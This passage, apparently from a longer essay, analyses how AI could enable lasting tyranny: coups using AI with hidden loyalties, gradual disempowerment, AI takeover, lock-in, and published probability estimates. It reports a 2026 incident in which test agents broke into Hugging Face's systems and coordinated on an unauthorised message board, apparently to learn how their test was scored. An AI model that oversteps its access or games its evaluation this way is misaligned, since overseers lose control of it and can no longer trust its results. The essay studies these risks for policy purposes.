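The most attractive option would be to lower the risk of extinction without creating a dominating power. Bostrom proposes "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because it could make bombs easier to build, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The order of inventions matters even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of an effective missile shield, which would matter a lot if it came before several countries had intercontinental missiles, and perhaps much less afterwards.

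Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of the idea "d/acc", where the "d" stands for both "defensive" and "decentralised". He wants to speed up the development of defences that people can use without depending on a central authority. For example, an air filter in a school removes viruses from the air without monitoring anyone. With enough defences like that, people would need a Panopticon to stop fewer threats.

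Relying on defences may fail because some dangers have no defence. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks some may be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people have invented. If there were a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on Earth, he says, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it. He finds that example implausible but takes self-copying machines more seriously. Suppressing research worldwide would require much of the policing that the defences were supposed to replace.

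Defensive technologies can also be hard to identify. Research that makes vaccines cheaper to produce may do the same for pathogens. Restrictions mostly bind the people who obey them, so a ban on a new way of enriching uranium might stop a power company but not a secret weapons programme.

Ćirković thinks researchers could do better by mapping in advance how technologies depend on one another and where they tend to fail. They could then identify the most dangerous inventions, the "black balls" in the urn, and avoid developing them. He accepts that the task is enormous, but notes that experts have often called things impossible shortly before somebody did them. Secrecy may be the larger difficulty, because a detailed map of the most dangerous inventions would help anyone who wanted to build one, so somebody would have to control access to it.

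Premise 1 is therefore strongest if most dangerous inventions have defences that people can use for themselves. If many have no such defences, a secure future may need some central control, and its freedom will depend on whether people can hold the controllers to account.

### Dividing control

People could divide control of powerful technology among several countries, companies or public bodies instead of trusting one authority. Each could resist another's attempt to rule everyone, and a person mistreated by one might find help from another.

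Without a dominating power, more actors would be able to cause a disaster. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each holder of a deadly technology has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with it this century. If five holders act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Holders might take more risks if they feared and raced one another, or fewer if they inspected one another's laboratories.

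Dividing power among several blocs may not prevent tyranny either, since they might agree to leave one another alone, as Orwell expected of his super-states. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought says that AI might make such an agreement last by enforcing it, though she is unsure that this is technically possible. She also thinks that evenly matched AI companies could still leave the important decisions to a small group of their executives. Even if five blocs restrained one another, that would do little for people who had no power within any of them.

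A more limited option is to centralise control over one dangerous step. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. The firms could refuse an order for a dangerous virus without intruding on their customers' private lives. But this protects people only against threats that need the firms' services, and perhaps only until somebody finds a way around them.

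Within a country, Hadshar wants the legislature, the judiciary and investigative journalists to have excellent AI systems, as well as the executive. She thinks governments will have to use AI, because otherwise companies that use it will outmanoeuvre them. If ministers could use AI to draft and defend a thousand-page emergency law overnight, members of parliament would need comparable AI to check it for harmful clauses, such as one postponing the next election.

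Knowing about the clause might not be enough to stop it. A court can declare an order illegal, but it depends on other people or machines to enforce the ruling. If the police and the army were machines loyal to the president, better legal research would not protect the judges. All the branches of government might also buy their systems from one company, which would then have influence over each of them.

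Some safeguards also move the danger from one group to another. Government supervision of AI companies may make a coup by a company less likely but make it easier for officials to misuse the companies' systems. Hadshar finds the same problem with audits that look for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a system serve a particular person. An audit might stop a chief executive from taking over an army, but it might also remove a hidden switch that a well-meaning company had installed to disable its systems if a president tried to seize power with them. She compares the task to designing the American constitution, where each new check raised the question of what would check it.

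### AI that refuses to help seize power

Amodei fears that tyrants will have machines that never refuse an order, but designers might build machines that do refuse. Cullen O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI propose "law-following AI", which developers would train not to break the law. Hadshar thinks this would be a good rule for systems that work for governments. If a president who had lost an election ordered an army of such machines to surround parliament, they would refuse.

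A machine that obeys the law can protect people only as well as the law does. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without it. The vote took place under threats from Nazi stormtroopers and after the arrest of many opposition members, but a machine that followed the law as written might still have obeyed the decrees that came afterwards. Designers could tell machines to refuse every illegitimate seizure of power, including those that appear legal. The machines would then have to judge which governments were legitimate. That would give them some of the power that the Turkish army claimed as guardian of the republic, and people would need a way to correct them when they judged wrongly.

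A machine could instead refuse a disputed order until an independent court had ruled on it. This keeps the decision with people, but only while the court remains independent. The safeguard also fails if somebody secretly retrains the machine, so the audits, with their drawbacks, would still be necessary. Refusal would probably work better against a sudden and obvious coup than against a leader who changed the law a little at a time.

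### Moral diversity among the powerful

If some concentration of power proves unavoidable, it still matters how many people share it and how much their values differ. A dictator surrounded by flatterers may never hear a good objection. A larger group is more likely to include someone who notices a wrong the others have overlooked, such as the mistreatment of digital minds.

Different values also make useful bargains possible. Ten rulers might each care mostly about a project of their own, but value a pound spent on protecting wild nature a fifth as much as a pound spent on that project. Acting alone, none would pay to protect nature. But if all ten agree to give £1 each, every ruler gets £10 of spending on nature, which is worth £2 to them.

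The disadvantages of sharing power among many people are conflict and the danger that one of them would destroy everything. Suppose, with invented rates, that one person in 10,000 has a moral insight that would greatly improve the future, and one in a million would destroy everything if given the power to do it alone. A group of ten people chosen at random would have about a 0.1% chance of including someone with the insight. A group of 10,000 would have a 63% chance, and only a 1% chance of including a destroyer. A group of a million would almost certainly include someone with the insight, but would have a 63% chance of including a destroyer.

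On these figures, the best size for the ruling group is in the tens of thousands. It would be larger if members could stop one another from doing irreversible harm, because one destructive member would then be less dangerous. The figures also assume that the rulers differ as much as randomly chosen people do. The leaders of a coup would probably share a background and many opinions, so a thousand of them might provide no more variety than a few dozen randomly chosen people.

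Even a varied ruling group could dominate everyone outside it. In a world of eight billion, a million rulers would be only one in every 8,000 people.

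## How mass subjugation could come about and become permanent

Premise 2 of the argument is that mass subjugation is possible and could last. Most people who ever lived were probably subject to rulers they could not remove, but people have often escaped such rule. According to 80,000 Hours, the research institute V-Dem classes every country before 1849 as autocratic, but 91 countries, just over half, as democratic today. No regime has ever ruled most of humanity. The Mongols controlled about 30% of the world's people, and communist governments about 33% in the mid-1980s.

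### Why past tyrannies ended

Totalitarian regimes try to remake how people behave, using terror, an official ideology and control of the army, the media and the economy. In *What the Future*, a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), he concludes that they could have lasted much longer than they did. He admits that there are few cases to study, and that the fall of the whole Soviet bloc counts as roughly one case.

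War ended Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. Caplan thinks Hitler would have stayed in power for life if he had attacked fewer countries, as his generals wanted. A regime with far better AI than its rivals might not have to fear foreign armies, because it could conquer or threaten those rivals and then watch for anyone trying to catch up. Caplan doubts that any country could keep a breakthrough to itself for long enough. But a short lead would matter more if AI sped up research. If AI squeezed ten years of progress into one, a country six months ahead would have weapons that its rivals would normally need five years to match.

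Caplan argues that revolt mattered less than people tend to assume. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and living conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. The later Soviet Union also kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so he expects better surveillance to add little to a regime's lifespan. Romania fits this account less well, because Nicolae Ceaușescu had not softened his rule when crowds overthrew him in December 1989, after the army changed sides. Surveillance that found the organisers early might have saved him, as might an army of machines that stayed loyal.

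Caplan argues that succession was the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao, and Gorbachev lost control of his modest reforms. The danger comes from doubters inside the ruling party who hide their opinions until they reach the top. Caplan suggests that brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify them. Rulers who did not age would seldom need successors. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for decades, has already spent millions on research into extending life, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. 80,000 Hours describes another possibility, in which a dictator leaves control of the army and the police to an AI system instructed to keep ruling as he did.

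The doubters had usually seen how people lived elsewhere. Senior officials travelled and could tell that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, as communist Albania did, but then it could not borrow new ideas and would fall behind its rivals. Caplan thinks a totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. As Bostrom also warned, no better society would be left to compare it with, and it could stagnate safely because nobody would overtake it. A few totalitarian super-states like Orwell's might be nearly as stable, provided none of them liberalised and made the others look bad.

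### Rulers who need nobody's cooperation

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the people they rule are always stronger. Dean Ball took up this point in September 2026, arguing, like Amodei, that rulers depend on people to carry out their orders. He added that they also need people willing to pay taxes.

A failed coup in Germany shows how much a ruler can depend on people's cooperation. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, took Berlin with a few thousand troops. Senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off the city's water and electricity. He gave up within five days. Ball worries that machines could do the work of all these people. A future coup leader might have automated weapons, an automated civil service and an income from data centres,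 so a strike would not affect him. Ball adds that people could lose their power while they still voted and the constitution still promised them freedom.

Oil income has already freed some governments from part of their dependence on their citizens. The Saudi monarchy needs little tax on wages and holds no national elections, although it still needs soldiers and police. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gains an income that does not depend on its citizens' work. Norway's example is only mildly reassuring, however, because its government still needed its citizens for nearly everything else.

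The need for people's cooperation would also disappear gradually. Until machines could repair the drones, run the power stations and update the software, people would have to do those jobs, and any of those people could refuse.

### How earlier technologies affected coercion

Eli Whitney invented the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from its seeds, in 1793. A worker could clean about a pound of the common short-fibred cotton in a day by hand, and about fifty with a gin. The gin saved labour in cleaning cotton but increased the demand for slaves to grow and pick it, because it made the crop profitable across the American South. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Demand from British mills and the government's seizure of new land from Native Americans also contributed to the rise.

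The cotton gin automated one step of cotton production and made forced labour more valuable in the other steps. AI that automates only some tasks could do the same. AI that automated nearly all tasks would remove the economic motive for forcing people to work, but it would also remove the leverage workers get from being able to strike. Drexler feared that a state with such AI would discard its people.

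Other inventions have weakened tyrants. Caplan acknowledges that photocopiers and fax machines helped people in the Soviet bloc learn about the outside world and organise resistance. But he thinks the effect of past technology is a poor guide to the future, and that some later invention will probably give totalitarian rulers what they lacked.

The best evidence about AI so far comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues combined records of almost 3 million government contracts with reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial-recognition systems and cameras in the months after unrest in their area. To estimate whether the systems worked, the economists used the weather, which affects how much people protest. Weather that usually led to more protests had less effect in places that had already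 bought a lot of the technology.

The companies that won these contracts went on to produce roughly 50% more software, some of it for commercial customers. A government whose surveillance programme also strengthens its technology industry may therefore avoid Caplan's dilemma, in which a regime has to choose between isolation and progress. Still, the study covers one country over a few years. It measured whether people protested less, which doesn't show that a regime can last for centuries.

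### A deliberate seizure of power

Mass subjugation could come about in at least three ways. The most familiar is a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people might use AI to take over a country. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. A small group might also have sole access to the most capable AI, giving them better weapons, hacking and strategy than anyone who tried to stop them.

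Coups usually need many accomplices, and any of them might reveal the plot or back out. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. AI systems used in place of human accomplices would not reveal the plot or back out unless somebody had designed them to.

A coup would capture only one country, and no country has as much as a fifth of the world's population. It would lead to mass subjugation only if that country then dominated others, or if coups also happened in several large countries. 80,000 Hours thinks the second may be more realistic. A government could subjugate its own population indefinitely with technology it had bought, copied or stolen, without conquering any other country.

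### A gradual loss of influence

People might also lose their influence without anybody trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies and governments now serve people reasonably well, and gives two reasons for this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work, so they would fail if they neglected people for long.

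Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply a customer with coffee because she can pay for it, and she can usually pay because she has a job. In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want.

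Each step towards mass subjugation might be sensible for whoever took it. Competition would push companies to let AI make their decisions, as in Ball's lecture. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to do, which would make employers more dependent on AI. A government that received most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring voters. AI companies could also spend some of their profits influencing laws and public opinion.

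Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. People might stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but lose any say in what the economy is for. In the worse case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities. Either outcome would be subjugation only if governments or machine-run companies could treat people as they pleased, which is more likely once people's work is no longer needed.

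In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) thinks this account leaves out resistance. The account contains many processes that worsen the loss of influence and none that slow it down. He points out that beliefs can change events, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expected to lose their influence might act before they lost it, so he thinks serious conflict over AI could break out before AI is very powerful.

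Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it. Each defence depends on others that are also weakening. Voters might want a law to protect jobs, for example, while companies use their new wealth to oppose it. If Jedlička is right, a quiet decline is less likely, but resistance might still fail. A government might even use the conflict to justify taking emergency powers, so resistance to a gradual loss of influence could end in a deliberate seizure of power.

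### Rule by AI systems

In the third case, AI systems themselves would rule. They might take power against their makers' wishes, or people might hand it to them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball cites the attack as a sign that agents can go beyond their assigned tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and coordinated it through an unauthorised message board. METR believed the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the agents' test was scored. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can cooperate without permission, but weak evidence that they would want to govern people.

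A human coup might make an AI takeover easier. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the means of seizing power, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control. If the systems had aims of their own, they might end up holding power instead of the plotters.

### Why such an order could last

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), an earlier paper that Finnveden wrote with Carl Shulman and the physicist Jess Riedel, argues that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. AGI means AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do.

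Human institutions change because their members die and their successors understand the rules differently, whereas a computer can store its instructions exactly. If an institution keeps three copies of the instructions, each copy might have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of going wrong at a particular place. If the institution compares the copies yearly and restores any that disagrees with the other two, this safeguard can fail only when at least two copies go wrong in the same year. If p is the chance that one copy goes wrong, the chance of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3 in a million each year. With five copies it is about 1 in 100 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so they don't apply to an attacker who alters all of them at once.

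Even if an institution stores its founder's instructions exactly, somebody has to apply them to new situations. An order to "protect the nation" might be hard to interpret after a thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution could keep the original AI system, or a digital copy of the founder's brain, and restart it from its original state whenever a question arose. If the system in charge had slowly changed its views, its answers would differ from those of the restarted copy.

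Their argument assumes that people know how to build AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and that the institution is too strong for any rival to overthrow. These are large assumptions, and neither holds today. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and counts it among the weakest parts of his case that this century is unusually important.

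### The case against permanence

An evolutionary psychologist raises a more basic objection in *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*. As long as people have children, heredity will change both the rulers and the ruled. A dictator may want his family to rule forever, but his descendants will not all share his abilities or wishes. His subjects would also be under pressure to evolve ways of resisting the regime, just as gazelles evolve ways of escaping cheetahs.

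The author asks for a plausible account of oppression that lasts over a hundred generations. That is about 2,500 years, so the objection still allows for a tyranny that lasts longer than any state in history. Commenters suggest that the regime could control reproduction, breed people to be docile or put an ageless ruler in charge. One compares the regime to the human body, which has become good at stopping its own cells from rebelling, although cancer shows that it sometimes fails.

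The psychologist argues that an AI ruler could not oppress people permanently. If its values are fixed, its subjects will eventually find a weakness that it cannot correct. If it can adapt, its values will change too, and the oppression will not last. This argument confuses an AI's goals with its methods. A chess program's goal is always to win, but it plays differently against different opponents. An AI might likewise keep the same goal while learning new ways to control people. The argument is stronger if learning tends to change a system's goals, and nobody knows how much that would happen over centuries.

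Rulers may also turn against each other. Members of a ruling committee would have to agree on who commanded the machines, and a member who feared a purge might try to take control first. A single ruler would avoid that problem, but the regime would then depend on one person's judgment. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and that Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. People in such regimes are afraid to report bad news. AI advisers might report it honestly, unless the ruler had trained them to please him.

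Other countries would have strong reasons to act before anyone achieved world domination. They could form alliances, steal the technology or threaten war. Such resistance makes a world regime harder to establish, but offers little protection once one exists, because the rivals would be gone.

Motive is another difficulty. The psychologist asks why a ruler with machines to do all the work would use resources to keep billions of people in subjection. We may stop farming animals once we can grow meat without them, and an AI that had been exploiting people might find a better source of whatever it wanted. People would then face extinction or neglect instead of lasting servitude. This argument does not apply to rulers who enjoy power over others or want to enforce a religion. It may not apply to digital minds either, because if they did the work, their owner would still have a reason to keep them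 in servitude.

### How permanent it would have to be

Definitions of lock-in differ in how much they demand. One of those collected in *What is lock-in?* requires only that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. Riedel's requires a single decision-making power at the top of the world order, with values that do not change. It helps to separate four degrees of irreversibility:

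1. The people living under the regime can end it, though at a cost, as Poles did in 1989.
2. They cannot end it themselves, but a foreign army or the ruler's death might, as happened to Nazi Germany.
3. It will probably last for many centuries, whatever anyone does.
4. It will last for as long as there is anybody to rule.

Removing a few causes of collapse would not take a regime from the second degree to the third. Suppose, with invented figures, that war, revolt, succession and the example of other societies each have a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year. The regime then has about a 4% chance of ending each year and lasts 25 years on average. If technology removes three of these causes, the average rises only to 100 years.

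| Chance of ending each year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | Practically none |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% |

To be likely to last a thousand years, a regime must be able to survive almost every threat, including those nobody has thought of. This is the strongest reason to doubt the more confident claims about permanence. It applies less strongly to a world regime, which would have no rivals to fight a war with and no other societies to serve as an example to its subjects, and which might use AI to deal with revolt and succession.

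The case against taking the gamble does not depend on the fourth degree. A tyranny of a hundred years would be a catastrophe, but people could still build a free future afterwards. It matters more how often free societies would fall into tyranny compared with how often tyrannies would end. If a free world had a 0.1% chance a year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny had a 1% chance a year of ending in freedom, people would live under tyranny about 9% of the time in the long run. If the tyranny's chance of ending were 0.01% a year, the figure would be about 91%, even though every tyranny would eventually fall.

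## How likely it is, and what the estimates are worth

Those rates are only illustrations. Several people have tried to estimate how likely lasting tyranny or a takeover is, and their answers range from 0.3% to more than 50%, in large part because they counted different outcomes and made different assumptions.

### The published estimates

In his 2008 chapter on totalitarianism, Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and he described how various developments would change his estimate. For example, if cheap genetic tests could predict personality, he would lower it to 3% if parents were free to use them as they liked, but raise it to 10% if governments regulated them heavily.

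The number of countries mattered much more. Caplan's estimate was 0.1% if that number did not fall over the thousand years, and 25% if it fell to one. A world government of any kind requires the number to fall to one, so his 5% implies about a 20% chance of a single world state (20% × 25% = 5%). Someone who thinks a world state is much less likely could accept the rest of his reasoning and still reach a far lower figure.

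Stephen Clare's 2024 *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, gives a rough estimate of 0.3%, or about 1 in 330, over roughly the next century. One reader reported Clare's figure as about 1 in 30,000, for a totalitarian regime that controls the world indefinitely. That is about ninety times lower, but changing a single guess accounts for the difference, as the calculation below shows.

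More recently, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that its makers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Forethought's newsletter carried the piece in November, and its author uses the name nonplus on the forum LessWrong.

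AI systems that did not do what people intended might take control themselves. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes people will be more careful than that, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high under realistic policies.

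*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post, gives the highest estimate, a probability of more than 50% that present trends lead to stable autocracy. The post includes a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027. Its author expects parts of the argument to be wrong and asks readers to criticise the model.

| Estimate | Event | Conditions | Method | Probability |
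|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | None | Judgement | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours, 2024 | A regime gains a decisive advantage over its rivals and entrenches itself, over about a century | None | Three guesses multiplied | 0.3% |
| nonplus, November 2026 | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | Judgement and a simple model | About 23% |
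| Christiano, November 2026 | AI systems take over | People build AI as fast as they can | Judgement | About 50% |
| *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Stable autocracy | Present trends continue | Judgement, with a simulation | Over 50% |

Caplan's and Clare's estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5% covers ten centuries, or about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly. But both estimates are now out of date. Caplan wrote long before today's AI systems existed, and a forecaster who expects superintelligence within decades would not spread the risk evenly over a thousand years.

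### Why the 2024 and 2026 figures differ

Clare multiplied three guesses. He gave a 25% chance that future technology, AI above all, would make it technically possible for a regime to entrench itself. If it did, he gave a 25% chance that some leader or group would try. If they tried, he gave them a 5% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeeding:

25% × 25% × 5% ≈ 0.3%.

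Changing only the last guess from 5% to 0.05% would give about 1 in 32,000, close to the lower figure that Clare's reader reported.

The 2026 figure is about 74 times higher than Clare's, partly because nonplus assumes aligned superintelligence. That would presumably make entrenchment possible, so a fair comparison sets Clare's first guess to 100%. His result then rises to 1.25%, and the 2026 figure is about 18 times higher.

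A higher chance of an attempt could not account for the rest of the gap between the two estimates. Even if someone were certain to try, Clare's 5% chance of success would make the overall probability only 5%. Reaching 23% would then require a 23% chance of success, more than four times his guess. With his 25% chance of an attempt, it would require a 92% chance of success. The two estimates cover different events, since 25 people could control the future without running a totalitarian state. But the largest disagreement seems to be about whether a bid for control would work.

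Clare thought it would probably fail, partly because a totalitarian superpower would threaten every other country, so they would work hard to stop it. One critic replied that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. Autocracies produce perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the world's output today. If none reformed and they kept that share, they might control a similar share of the future. The critic agreed that one regime was very unlikely to control most of the future, but thought there was perhaps a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would keep a substantial part.

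This is a fair objection to relying on other countries' resistance, though alliances between autocracies have often been short. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after his pact with Stalin, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other on their border in 1969. Today's shares of output are also a poor guide to shares in the distant future.

*By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* challenges Clare's 5% more directly. It gives no probability but argues that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI) can defeat any opposition. If an American defence agency built the first one and the head of the project decided to seize power, nobody could do much about it. On that view, an attempt by the person in control would nearly always succeed.

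That argument assumes somebody already controls a superintelligence, but rivals may be able to act before then. This is mainly why nonplus gives only about 8% to the routes in which the head of an AI company seizes control without partnering with a head of government. The company's own government could see the company becoming too powerful and would have the means to stop it. Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. An elected leader already commands the army and the police, which would make the kind of takeover described in *AI-enabled coups* easier to carry out.

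The chance of success depends heavily on how much warning other people get and whether they use it. If AI improves gradually and in public, parliaments and foreign governments may have years to respond, and Clare's low figure is easier to believe. If most of the progress happens within months inside one secret project, they may learn of the danger too late.

Both estimates also leave out some relevant outcomes. Clare's last step requires an advantage over rival countries, so it excludes a regime that entrenches itself only at home, which 80,000 Hours thinks may be the more likely danger. And nonplus counts only groups of fewer than 25, so it would exclude a ruling party with a thousand influential members. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes milder kinds of concentration that would also exceed that limit. For example, automation might shift wealth to capital owners, or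 one country might dominate the world and share power among its own citizens.

### From control to subjugation

A few people could control humanity's future without mass subjugation. Twenty people might decide how humanity settles other planets and what the largest companies build, while independent courts still protected everyone else's homes, jobs and families. Most people would have lost their say in humanity's future, but nobody could treat them arbitrarily. They would be subjugated only if the group also had power over their lives that nobody could contest or take away.

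A scenario that 80,000 Hours discusses with Rose Hadshar is a borderline case of subjugation. Americans still vote, and the candidate who promises them the most material benefits wins, but a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and investments and shape what people hear and believe. People go along with this because they are growing rich. If voters could still remove the oligarchs, they would not be subjugated. But people who get their information from the oligarchs might never want to remove them, and elections that never threaten anyone's power are weak evidence that voters could.

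80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives two reasons to expect the worse outcome. Unchecked power has led to tyranny and atrocities in the past, and people who hold it will probably use their advantage in AI to keep it. King Juan Carlos of Spain is one exception. He inherited Franco's powers in 1975 and gave up most of them under the democratic constitution of 1978, but he governed a country with strikes, an organised opposition and neighbours whose goodwill he needed. Rulers with an army of machines and no foreign rivals would face much less pressure to give up power, so examples like his probably make control by a few look safer than it would be.

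Some definitions already include this further step. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* requires that a single actor or small group severely and lastingly disempower a majority of people. This definition is closer to mass subjugation than one based on control by fewer than 25 people. A forecaster who used it could count a ruling party of several hundred, but would exclude twenty people who ran the world's AI systems under laws that others could enforce.

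Estimating the probability of mass subjugation requires removing the conditions from the 23% and then adding this step. The table does this for three sets of made-up inputs, keeping the 23% fixed.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives this century | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| If so, it does what its controllers intend | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| If so, fewer than 25 people gain control | 23% | 23% | 23% |
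| If so, their control becomes mass subjugation | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| **All four** | **1%** | **6%** | **15%** |

Two people who fully accept the 23% could therefore differ by a factor of about fourteen on the risk that concerns them. The table also covers only human rulers. Its middle column implies a 28% chance (70% × 40%) of superintelligence that does not do what its controllers intend. If a quarter of those cases left people alive under the rule of machines, the total would rise by 7 percentage points to about 13%. Christiano's coin flip cannot simply replace that 7%, because an AI takeover might kill people rather than rule them.

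### The chance of a free future

Whether the gamble is worth taking also depends on the chance of a free future, which is smaller than the chance of avoiding subjugation. If there is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people gain control, the other 77% still includes rule by a somewhat larger group, wars, stagnation and futures much like the present. Solving alignment makes some disasters less likely but does not guarantee that people share the benefits.

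Published forecasts are less help here. William MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought published in 2025, argue that survival alone would not bring humanity close to the best possible future. That claim is about the future's overall value, which is different from whether people are free, because a future could fall far short of the best and still be free in the sense used here, or do well on some measure of value while a few people ruled it.

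Premise 3 of the argument for taking the risk concerns how much going ahead would change each probability, but the estimates in the first table give only totals. If the chance of mass subjugation were 15% after going ahead and 12% after declining, because dictators would gain other new tools, going ahead would add 3 percentage points. If the chance after declining were 1%, going ahead would add 14. Caplan's and Clare's figures can't be used as the chance after declining, because neither separates a world that builds superintelligence from one that declines to.

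### Whether the numbers should inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on numbers like these at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is about forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. They republished the essay in October 2026 because they thought the newer forecasts were no more rigorous. They object that people give a probability more respect than a verbal opinion, even when the probability is only a guess. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI forecasters.

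One way for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic, Narayanan and Kapoor write, is to point to similar cases in the past, as insurers do with the records of other drivers. They argue that human extinction by AI has no such cases. Subjugation has somewhat similar ones, such as coups and tyrannies, but the estimate depends on which cases the forecaster chooses. About half of the coups attempted since 1950 have succeeded, while every attempt to conquer the world has failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from an unbroken run of failures, puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2). Ten serious attempts at world conquest would give the next one about an 8% chance, and fifty would give it about 2%. Clare's 5% lies between them. But the rule treats the next attempt as similar to the earlier ones, and people worry about AI because it might make the next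 attempt different.

A forecaster could also work from a theory, as astronomers do when they use known physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. Nobody has a comparable theory of when people seize power. Although Clare's calculation resembles a deduction, its three inputs are guesses. If each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from about 0.01% to about 8%.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. nonplus openly describes the 23% as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model can make those guesses consistent with one another but can't provide evidence for them.

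Apart from these doubts about accuracy, Narayanan and Kapoor make the political objection that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from publishing their AI models, for instance, it owes those companies an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 23% does not count as one. This seems right about the ban, but a government that allows the technology also imposes a risk on people. It does so because it believes the risk is small, and reasonable people can reject that belief too.

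Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the actual pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures. It follows years of argument with environmentalists who predicted disaster, and says that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, with remedies more readily available than people expect. The 2026 estimate by nonplus partly follows the recommendation, giving a probability for each route and naming the obstacles to it. A reader who thinks governments would fail to notice a company's growing power can therefore raise the 8% without reconsidering the other figures.

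The usual reply to the critics is that people who refuse to state a probability still have to decide. A town might consider a £10 million barrier that would prevent £1 billion of flood damage. If it cares only about the expected cost, it should build the barrier when the chance of a flood is above 1%. A council that decides not to build because nobody can know the chance has acted as if it were below 1%. In the same way, a government that lets companies build superintelligence has acted as if the likely gains outweigh the likely losses, whether or not anyone has estimated them.

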